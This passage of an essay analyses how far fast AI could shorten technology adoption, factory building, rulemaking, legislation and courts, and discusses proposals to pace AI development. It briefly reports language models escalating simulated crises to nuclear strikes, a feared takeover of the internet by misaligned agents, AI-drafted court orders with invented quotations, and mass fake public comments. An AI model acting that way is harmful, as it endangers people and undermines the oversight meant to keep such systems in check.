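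Removing either cause could remove nearly all of the delay, so it makes little sense to assign 60 per cent to one and 40 per cent to the other. The model concerns old expertise more than old buildings, but both gave owners a reason to keep what they had. The gains required a new building, and the owner's existing building and skills affected when a new one was worth its cost.

Fast minds could have designed the new factories in days, but they could have persuaded owners to scrap working mills only by finding designs with a much larger advantage. Office work is easier to reorganise than a mill in one respect, because new software doesn't require a new building. But according to the summary of David's article, a firm's data and procedures don't wear out, so the firm may never have to replace them.

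### Does AI have to spread at human speed?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, at the pace that people and organisations change. They count those technologies as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the development and uptake of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people start using the products early, and wider adaptation follows. A better model speeds up the first stage but not necessarily the later ones. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

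*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, sets out both sides of the dispute. Its reasons to expect slow adoption include regulatory approval, legal liability, reorganisation, and opposition from workers and the public. It also describes the productivity J-curve, the idea that firms must invest in reorganising for a long time before the gains show up in economic statistics.

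The reply to the comparison with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI system could help with its own installation. It could learn a job from a firm's records and staff, adapt to the software already in use and fix problems as they arose, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it or work out why an installation had failed. Hiring might then be a better comparison. A firm can take on a new manager within months and without rebuilding the office, because a person can fit into an organisation as it is.

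This is a good answer to delays from adoption work, such as connecting systems, training staff and rewriting procedures. It is less convincing about trust and responsibility. A firm can rely on a new manager fairly soon, partly because employment contracts, insurance and the courts already settle much of what happens if the manager fails. Similar arrangements for AI would take time to develop, and a capable system could draft them but could not agree to them for everyone.

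Some parts of a job also come up rarely. A system that learned the rest of a finance department's work in a day would still have to wait for its first year-end accounts, or learn from the records of earlier ones. But once one copy had learned the job, the firm could put copies of it in all its offices, which it can't do with a new manager.

The evidence that Sarma and colleagues review can't settle this question, because it mostly concerns much weaker systems. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. Both results are consistent with slow adoption, but neither study involved a system that can learn a job on its own. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months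 of its launch, but that isn't a test either, because people could sign up without reorganising anything.

### What adoption surveys measure

The share of American firms that report using AI, in answer to the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The figures appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50 per cent in less than five years.

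Electric motors took 20 years to go from 5 to 50 per cent of all the power that drove factory machinery. Comparing this with the share of firms that use AI exaggerates AI's relative speed, because a firm may count as an AI user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. A count of firms also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 100,000, unless the survey adjusts for size.

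Large firms have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The figure could stay flat even if agents pay off. A firm whose gain grew from 1 per cent of profit to 10 per cent would count the same in both years. Firms that have just begun to use agents widely may still be paying for the reorganisation, as the J-curve predicts. If competitors all cut their costs at the same time, they may have to lower their prices, which passes the gain to customers. Even a "yes" is partly a guess, because executives can't easily separate AI's effect on profit from other influences that year.

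However, the 40 per cent figure is weak evidence of deep change. A company can scale up agents in customer service while its budget rounds, contracts and product launches take as long as before. In software, as the previous section described, coding activity rose far more than releases did. Neither adoption figure measures how long anything takes. To find out whether AI shortens business cycles, researchers would need to know when firms proposed, approved and finished their projects, and compare similar projects with and without AI.

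### Firms built around AI

A firm that starts with AI has no staff to retrain, no old software to connect and no department that can block the change. Growing businesses had a similar advantage during electrification. According to the summary of David's article, the best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Firms elsewhere waited for old buildings to wear out.

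A hypothetical accounting firm with ten people and thousands of AI agents could analyse a new service, approve it and prepare the agents to provide it, all in a day. But clients would want evidence that its work is accurate, and for tax returns this might mean waiting to see whether the tax authority objects. The firm would also need the same licences as its competitors and depend on the same banks and insurers.

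The firm also has to wait until clients are free to switch. If every client has a three-year contract with another firm, and the end dates are evenly spread, only a third of the contracts will expire in the first year. Better analysis won't make them expire sooner, though a lower price might persuade some clients to pay a penalty and leave early.

Growth also takes time. A newcomer with 0.1 per cent of a market needs about nine doublings to reach half of it. That takes nine years if it doubles every year, or three if it doubles every four months. In the American data that Atkeson and Kehoe designed their model to match, new plants start small and often fail, while those that survive tend to grow for as long as 20 years. Growth took that long partly because each plant had to learn methods that were hard to transfer between organisations. AI workers could remove much of that delay, since a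 firm can copy a trained system.

Newcomers can also speed up a market without taking it over, because established firms may imitate or buy them. Older firms may survive for years if a newcomer is only slightly cheaper, but they could lose most of their clients as contracts expire if it offers the same service at a tenth of the price.

Sandberg's point about the slowest participant implies that firms built around AI could move fastest when they deal with one another. That advantage shrinks when a physical product has to be made and delivered.

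### How long a new factory takes

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that money is almost unlimited but that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. The table gives the estimated time needed for new capacity.

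| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Conversion of an existing car plant in the United States | 6–10 months |

The fastest estimate relies heavily on Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The complete cycle was longer, because that figure excludes the planning before groundbreaking and the time from trial to full production. Since concrete doesn't set three times faster in Shanghai than in Ohio, much of the difference between countries probably comes from rules, the availability of builders and the distance to suppliers, although the totals don't show how much each contributes.

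If the pump manufacturer converted an old car plant in eight months instead of building a factory in 22, its cycle would fall from 37 months to 23. That saves 14 months, more than the 11 saved by all the other improvements in the example combined. AI could help the firm find a suitable plant, but the plant has to exist already, and other firms may want it too.

A finished factory also needs parts. For humanoid robots, the scarcest are high-precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million reducers of one main type each year, and a humanoid robot needs six of them. Existing suppliers could therefore support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. That is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, so the shortage would become serious only after robot production had grown a lot.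 Reducer makers can expand too, but robot makers have to wait while they do.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and that firms then spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. The estimates leave out robots that help to build more robots, which could speed up later stages of the expansion.

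Building ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Enough construction crews could build them all at the same time. But if designers wait to see how each generation of factories performs before designing the next, three years is enough time for four generations if each takes eight months, and only one if each takes two years.

Past emergencies show that how quickly production can grow depends heavily on the product. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite massive government funding. During the war in Ukraine, production of small piloted drones rose above two million a year, and that expansion began in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. A firm that can design its product for existing workshops and common parts can start production without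 waiting for a new building.

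## How far can lawmaking, regulation and other public decisions be compressed?

Intervals fixed by law, bargaining, and shortages of staff or information account for most of the time that laws, regulations and court cases take. The pump manufacturer, for example, waits six months for its permits however fast its own AI works. Part of that wait may be a notice period fixed by law, part may be negotiation with neighbours over noise, and the rest may be a backlog at an office with only two engineers. Fast minds would reduce the backlog and help a little with the negotiation, but would not shorten the notice period.

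### What the fixed intervals are for

| Interval | Usual length | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on a proposed US federal rule | 60 days | People the agency has never heard of can find the proposal and object |
| Wait before a major US rule takes effect | 60 days | Congress can overturn it |
| National parliaments' check on a draft EU law | 8 weeks | They can object that the matter belongs to member states |
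| Deadline to appeal in a US federal civil case | 30 days, or 60 if the government is a party | The loser can decide what to do, and the winner learns when the judgment is safe |
| Term of the US House of Representatives | 2 years | Members can act, and voters can judge what they did |

Some of these periods could shrink with little loss. An AI lawyer can read a judgment in seconds, so a week might be enough for most people to decide whether to appeal. A comment period is harder to shorten because it gives people time to hear about a proposal and gather evidence. Software could alert every affected business on the day of publication, but a farmer who wants to measure how a pesticide rule would affect a crop still needs a growing season. Terms of office depend even more on waiting for results. If elections came every six months, voters would judge most policies before their effects appeared.

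A fixed interval also adds less delay when it overlaps with other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a notice rule may have held up the first American COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. The notice period can explain only part of that gap, and the agency's reviewers needed some of the time to check the data. If the FDA had booked a provisional date before the results arrived, the notice period might have added no delay.

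### A US rule on silica dust

Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe in silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, put a stricter silica rule on its agenda in 1997. It consulted small businesses in 2003 and sent a draft proposal to the White House in February 2011. An executive order normally allows 90 days for that review, but the White House took about 30 months. Reading the draft would not have taken that long, so the reasons for the delay were presumably political. Employers opposed the rule, and a presidential election took place during the review.

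OSHA published the proposal on 12 September 2013. It took comments until 11 February 2014, held 14 days of hearings that spring, and accepted further submissions until 18 August. It published the final rule on 25 March 2016, and the rule took effect on 23 June, 1,015 days after the proposal. Enforcement on building sites began 15 months later.

Of those 1,015 days, 340 went to comments, hearings and follow-up submissions, 585 to analysis, writing and final review, and 90 to the wait before the rule took effect. If fast minds cut the 585 days to almost nothing, the rest would still take 430 days, making this part of the process 2.4 times faster. This estimate is optimistic because the final review also includes negotiation between officials. The period before 2013 could shrink much more, but only if the president's staff were willing to release the proposal.

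OSHA expected the silica rule to save more than 600 lives a year, so if that estimate was roughly right, each year of delay led to hundreds of deaths. Other OSHA standards were also slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Some were finished much faster than the average, so the law alone doesn't require seven years.

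Industry groups and unions challenged the silica rule. In December 2017, 21 months after publication, a federal appeals court rejected the industry's objections but told OSHA to reconsider a point the unions had raised. The case did not delay the rule much because most of it was already in force.

Courts can move far faster than usual when they have to. On 18 December 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute over the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. It ruled 30 days later, on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. But the ruling did not bring a quick result, because the president then repeatedly put off enforcement while he looked for a deal.

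Few cases get that kind of priority. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had more than 78,000 open cases in mid-2025. A typical trial lasts days, so most of the wait is for judges, barristers and courtrooms to become available. AI could free some of the judges' and barristers' time by preparing files and transcripts, but witnesses would still speak, and jurors would still listen, at human speed.

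### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how dangerous their uses are. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text.

| Date | Event | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 594 |
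| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 784 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 962 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force | 1,923 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2,416 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2,660 |

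Bargaining took up most of the first 962 days. Twenty-seven governments had to agree on a position, and members of Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments. AI could sort the amendments in an afternoon and suggest compromises, but the hard disputes, such as when the police may use face recognition, were between people who wanted different things. Delay can also be a bargaining tool. A government that holds out for months shows the others how much it cares about a point, and an AI negotiator that offered the final compromise on the first day would give up that advantage. The last round took only three days because the negotiators had a deadline and European elections were coming.

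The technology changed in the meantime. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed its position. The Commission's proposal had contained no separate duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. A much faster process would have produced a law without these duties, which would have needed amending almost at once.

After the deal, the Act took another 236 days to enter into force. Lawyers and translators checked the text in 24 languages, both institutions voted on it again, and it entered into force 20 days after publication. This stage looks the most compressible because AI could translate the text quickly. Somebody would still want to check the translation, since a mistranslated clause can cause years of litigation.

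Companies were then supposed to have two years to prepare for the main high-risk duties, due to begin in August 2026. But the technical standards for compliance were late. Two European standards bodies write these through committees of experts, many from the companies concerned, so the delay came from both a shortage of time and the need for consensus. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to postpone the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

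The amendment, which extended the deadline, became law in 250 days, nearly five times faster than the Act itself and six days before the old deadline. It had a narrower purpose, and anyone who disliked the details knew that the original duties would apply if they held out. The EU can evidently legislate in eight months when failure to agree has immediate consequences.

### Laws passed in days

Governments have sometimes acted much faster than usual without AI. When Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, depositors were emptying American banks, and two days later he closed them all. Congress met on 9 March. The House debated the Emergency Banking Act for about 40 minutes, the Senate passed it by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. The act let the government inspect the banks and reopen the sound ones. Many reopened the following week, and people began to bring their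 cash back.

The text was ready because Treasury and Federal Reserve officials, including some from the previous administration, had been working on it for days and could draw on earlier plans. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the banks had to reopen. But the bill got very little scrutiny, since most House members had no copy and heard a clerk read it aloud. Fifteen days later Congress passed another law to let state banks outside the Federal Reserve System borrow from it. The first act also extended the president's wartime power over financial transactions to peacetime emergencies, and Congress did not reverse that until 1977.

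The CARES Act of 2020, a pandemic relief package of about $2.2 trillion, took eight days from the Senate bill's introduction on 19 March to President Trump's signature on 27 March. The Senate passed it 96–0 and the House by voice vote. One part offered small businesses loans that they wouldn't have to repay if they kept their staff. To get the money out quickly, the government let firms vouch for their own eligibility.

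The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days, so Congress added more in April. In June it gave borrowers 24 weeks to spend the money instead of eight, because many businesses were still closed. Fraud was harder to correct. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans and grants might have gone to fraudsters, $64 billion of it from this programme. The agency itself put likely fraud across all those loans and grants at $36 billion. Even that is a large loss, but some of it was unavoidable if firms were to be paid before they collapsed.

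In both cases, lawmakers saved time by dropping steps. AI might have let them keep some of those steps without slowing down. In 1933 it could have given every member a plain summary of the bill and a list of the banks it left out. In 2020 it could have checked each loan application against tax records before any money was paid. But AI could not have supplied the agreement that made a 96–0 vote possible. Few laws have that much support, and good drafting alone would not get a bill passed in eight days if half the chamber opposed it.

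### AI in government offices

The best measurements so far concern reading. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts answers to public consultations by theme, on more than 50,000 responses about reform of the water industry. The tool took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At two minutes per response, a person would need about 1,670 hours to sort them, or ten months of full-time work. The tool therefore saved a lot of labour, but the public had been given eight weeks to respond, and ministers still had to decide what to do about the water companies.

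Another British tool, Extract, turns old planning maps and documents into digital data in about three minutes each, compared with the one or two hours the government says it takes by hand. This helps planning offices that have trouble finding their records, but nobody has shown how many days it takes off a planning decision.

Results for general office work are weaker. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial more closely and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

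Governments have bolder plans for drafting. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials at the US Department of Transportation wanted Google's Gemini to draft regulations in about 20 minutes, so that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The department's general counsel told staff that the rules only had to be good enough. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to speed up its lawmaking by 70 per cent. These figures are all targets. A quick draft can cause delays later, because American courts can send a rule back if the agency failed to give good reasons or answer important objections.

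Courts have already had to undo some AI-assisted work. In July 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. Both later explained that staff members had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers make the same mistake more often, and each false citation makes the opposing side and the judge look for a case that doesn't exist.

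AI also makes it easier to submit objections and comments to the government. In November 2025 the Guardian described Objector, a British service that drafts objections to a neighbour's planning application for £45, and quoted planning experts who feared such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. There was no count of how many extra objections it had caused. An older American case suggests the possible scale. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes used repeated text, which made them easier to detect, but a language model can write a different letter each time.

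Suppose AI cuts the time a council official needs for each objection from 30 minutes to 10, but the number of objections rises fivefold. The official then has two thirds more work. The council could have AI read all the objections, which seems fine for sorting them. But if residents use software to write objections and the council uses software to read them, councillors may no longer learn what residents think, and a real resident's unusual complaint could be harder to find than before.

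### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

The delays matter more if everything else speeds up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 compressed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months, and 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days.

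If people also thought ten times faster, none of this would change what they decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, and therefore add the version described earlier, in which people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. In both versions, President Kennedy and his advisers would have about 22 waking hours to deal with the missile crisis, instead of about 217.

They used the real 13 days to change their minds. On the first day most leaned towards bombing the missile sites, and they settled on a naval blockade only later in the week. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and a member of the group, wrote afterwards that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was describing his own side's success, and his claim can't be tested, but it fits what the group was saying on the first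 day. The Americans also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

AI advisers could have analysed the spy-plane photographs in seconds and made the case for a blockade within the first hour. But by a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, they would have had to do about 90 per cent of the deliberation in almost no time to fit 217 hours of it into 22. That is believable for photographs, ship positions and drafts of letters. It is much less believable for arguing, doubting and getting used to the idea of trading away American missiles in Turkey, because the president had to do those things himself if the decision was to be his.

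During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington also gained information over time that no adviser could have worked out. It learned that Moscow wanted to avoid a clash when Soviet ships stopped short of the blockade line, and it received Khrushchev's two letters on the eleventh and twelfth days. With AI on both sides, the two governments could have exchanged letters in minutes, but the ships would have sailed no faster, and Khrushchev also needed time to back down.

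The advice would also have to be good. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are far behind today's, and playing a leader isn't the same as advising one, so the result is weak evidence of what a current system would recommend. But it gives a president reason to want evidence that a system advises well before trusting it, and that evidence would be better gathered before the 22 hours began.

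MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable advisers could help a lot, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a limit. They recommend getting such tools into wide use before the acceleration begins. I am more hopeful about preparation than about advice during the crisis itself, if the Emergency Banking Act is any guide. The most important thinking behind that law happened before Congress met. Fast minds could draft and test responses to hundreds of possible emergencies while legislators still had months to argue about them. This works only for emergencies that somebody foresees, and legislators would have to spend time on events that will mostly never happen.

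### Slowing the technology instead

The other remedy is to leave government at its present speed and slow AI down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, often for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. In that time, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a system as capable as a country full of geniuses. He judged that the first policy measures were at least a year behind the technology. They lagged partly because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them.

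In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter says that competition will keep any company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development but were not yet asking anyone to do so. They also disagreed about the method. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

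In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to make their systems safer. More time for public deliberation would be a further benefit. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. The essay proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not expect legislation to arrive in time by itself, and he advised companies to set standards in parallel because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

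The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump refused. His objection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, was that the United States would lose ground to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump's worry is hard to dismiss, since a slowdown by one side gains less time the closer the other side is behind. It is also a reason to pursue the international part of the plan, which he could have done without agreeing to the rest.

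Others distrusted the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal comes from a company that is winning and preparing to sell shares. In early November, ABC News reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

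Since then the companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic moved the first large training stage of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which is still shorter than the usual comment period for one federal rule. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

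Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible US law. One provision would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Another would let the government block training or deployment when capabilities get ahead of safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

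At 90 days per model, a company would need about four generations of models to gain one year and eight to gain two. At 14 days, it would need 26 to gain one year. These figures assume that the wait delays the next model by its full length, but a company that could keep designing the successor with its older models would lose less time.

The law itself would also take time. The Business Times says Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, but the president still plays down safety concerns, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Some lawmakers want more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A wider range of proposals gives lawmakers more to negotiate.

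| Process | Time taken | Within one year? | Within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
| CARES Act | 8 days | Yes | Yes |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | 250 days | Yes | Yes |
| Silica rule from proposal to effect, with fast analysis | 430 days | No | Yes |
| Silica rule from proposal to effect, as it happened | 1,015 days | No | No |
| EU AI Act from proposal to entry into force | 1,198 days | No | No |

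An extra year or two would add to whatever time remains. If critical capabilities were otherwise 18 months away, two more years would make 42 months. That would be barely enough time for a law as slow as the AI Act to enter into force, and its main duties would not yet apply. But in September, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even a law as fast as the EU's amendment would come about two months after the early end of that range.

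## Can the human steps be removed instead of shortened?

Human participation sets a minimum duration for some processes, but only as long as people insist on taking part. Unlike the time a cell culture needs to grow, these limits can be removed by law, for example when a parliament abolishes a committee.

People who want to drop a step often lack the authority to do so. The pump manufacturer would gladly do without its permit, but that decision belongs to officials, who also answer to the factory's neighbours. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get around such obstacles, so it would have to persuade whoever has the authority. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* questions whether more intelligence would help much with this. People have had creative ideas for reforming American healthcare and defence procurement for decades, but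 the political will is missing. This objection is strong for reforms that need a legislative majority, but many steps can be removed without a new law.

### Six lawful ways to drop a step

Someone with authority can delegate decisions within set limits. English councillors let professional planning officers decide most applications, so only the large or disputed ones wait for a committee that may meet once a month. Honolulu's understaffed permit department lets architects hire private firms to check their plans, according to Architectural Record's *Should Architects Self-Certify Building Plans?* Delegating to software may require changing the law where existing rules name only officials or licensed professionals.

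A rule can also apply automatically when a condition is met. Until 1975, American Social Security payments usually rose only when Congress passed a law. Since then, they have risen automatically with consumer prices. The original formula, which Congress passed in 1972, mistakenly counted inflation twice for future pensioners, and Congress didn't correct it until 1977.

Officials can approve a whole class of cases in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bans civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, except on individually authorised flights for research and testing. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes that an operator should instead show once that its sonic booms will stay below a set pressure at the ground. The operator could then fly without seeking approval for each flight or route, as long as it kept to the conditions.

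Another way is to let people act first and check a sample afterwards. New York landlords can certify that they have repaired a fault, and the city audits some certificates. The city's housing department (NYC HPD) reports that in 2025 owners certified that they had corrected 42 per cent of violations in class C, the most hazardous class. Honest landlords no longer wait for an inspector, but if a landlord certifies falsely, a tenant may go without heating until somebody checks.

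Preparing for every likely outcome removes the work that would otherwise follow a decision. Before a British general election, civil servants draw up plans for each party that might win, so new ministers can start work the day after the vote. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many for a human staff to plan for, but fast minds could write a plan for each. The method works less well when preparation means building something, because it would cost too much to build 1,024 factories and use only one.

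Finally, a firm can move to a place with shorter procedures. In Australia, most early drug trials need approval from an ethics committee, but the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator. In the United States, a company must normally wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before first giving a new drug to people. Moving doesn't avoid the rules of the market where the product will be sold, so a company that tests its drug in Australia still needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans.

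None of these routes removes people entirely. Someone still sets the planning officer's limits or writes the pension formula, but one decision then covers thousands of cases, so later cases don't have to wait for a new decision.

### What each removal costs

Removing a replaceable human step does little harm once software has been shown to do the work as well. The main harm is that people lose practice. If nobody checks trial data by hand any more, few people may still know how to do it when the software fails.

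A required human step such as consent or a vote loses its purpose if someone else removes it, but the person it protects can sometimes waive it. American defendants, for example, can waive their right to a jury by pleading guilty. The right remains in law, but more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas. Critics object that the choice is often not free, because a defendant who insists on a trial risks a much longer sentence.

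Consent could decline in the same way. Suppose a clinic offers an appointment tomorrow to patients who let an AI agent consent for them, and one in three months to those who want to read the forms themselves. Consent would still be required, but most patients would probably leave it to the agent. People might also state their own wishes less often. They often discover what they want while working it out, so a machine's accurate early guess could save them an afternoon, or settle the question before they have thought about it.

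It is harder to say whether accountability and liability require a human. When an engineer signs a plan, everyone knows whom to sue and whose licence is at stake. She can lose that licence or go to prison, and software can't, so she has a stronger reason to check carefully. She can also explain the decision later to anyone it harmed. But compensation doesn't require a human signature, since a company could accept liability for everything its software approves and buy insurance. And a person who signs 500 AI-approved plans a day can't have read them properly, and would be blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch. Still, a large company may treat damages as a running cost, which would give it less reason to be careful than an engineer who could lose her career.

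New York's building rules suggest a way to keep someone accountable without much delay. If the professional responsible for a self-certified project withdraws, all work must stop until a successor takes over, according to an NYC Department of Buildings bulletin (2025). The project always needs a responsible person, but work can continue without that person approving every decision. A similar arrangement could work for AI if the responsible person had the power to stop the work and enough time to check a meaningful part of it.

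### Competition to drop slow steps

Suppose two firms improve the same product in rounds. AI completes each new design in two weeks, but one firm then spends two more weeks on human review. That firm completes 13 rounds a year, while its rival completes 26. If each round makes the product 1 per cent better, the rival's product will be 14 per cent better than the reviewing firm's after one year and 30 per cent better after two. The reviewing firm may drop its review even if its managers think the review is worthwhile.

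The strength of this pressure depends on who suffers from mistakes and how soon. If customers notice that unreviewed products break, they may go back to the slower firm. If the harm falls on strangers or appears years later, the faster firm keeps its advantage.

Cities and countries also compete. New York introduced self-certification of building plans in 1995 partly to stimulate development, and Los Angeles promised walk-in customers with small projects a permit within 90 minutes or their money back. A large market can resist some of this pressure by applying its rules to everything sold there, since a foreign drug company gains little from skipping a trial if Europe and America then refuse the drug.

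*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, gives another reason why countries may hold back. It argues that countries that ignore international norms rarely attract innovation, which also needs capital, educated people and the rule of law. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so it is harder to stop a technology from spreading than to prevent its invention. This makes the argument only a weak reason to expect countries to keep human steps, because software that can review a plan or a contract already exists, and a country could drop the human reviewer without inventing anything.

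Agreements to keep a human step are probably easiest to reach before anyone has gained much by dropping it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives may be feasible only if they are made beforehand. A future AI system could draft a better agreement, but by then the side that is ahead may have no reason to sign it.

### Why the limits on nuclear power and supersonic flight lasted

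Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. The restrictions on both lasted for decades, so competition doesn't always overcome such barriers.

Italy had four nuclear reactors at the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The next year, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and the country shut all four reactors by 1990. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) recounts that a later government planned new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. On 23 September 2026, the Senate approved a law to prepare for nuclear power by 81 votes to 51. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026)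 reports that the government now has 12 months to write the detailed rules. The law authorises no reactors, and Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste.

France, which borders Italy, gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Its success put less pressure on Italy than one might expect, because Italy could buy electricity from its neighbours' reactors without having any of its own. A country could likewise keep slow human procedures at home and import what faster countries produce, though it would depend on decisions that its own people had not reviewed.

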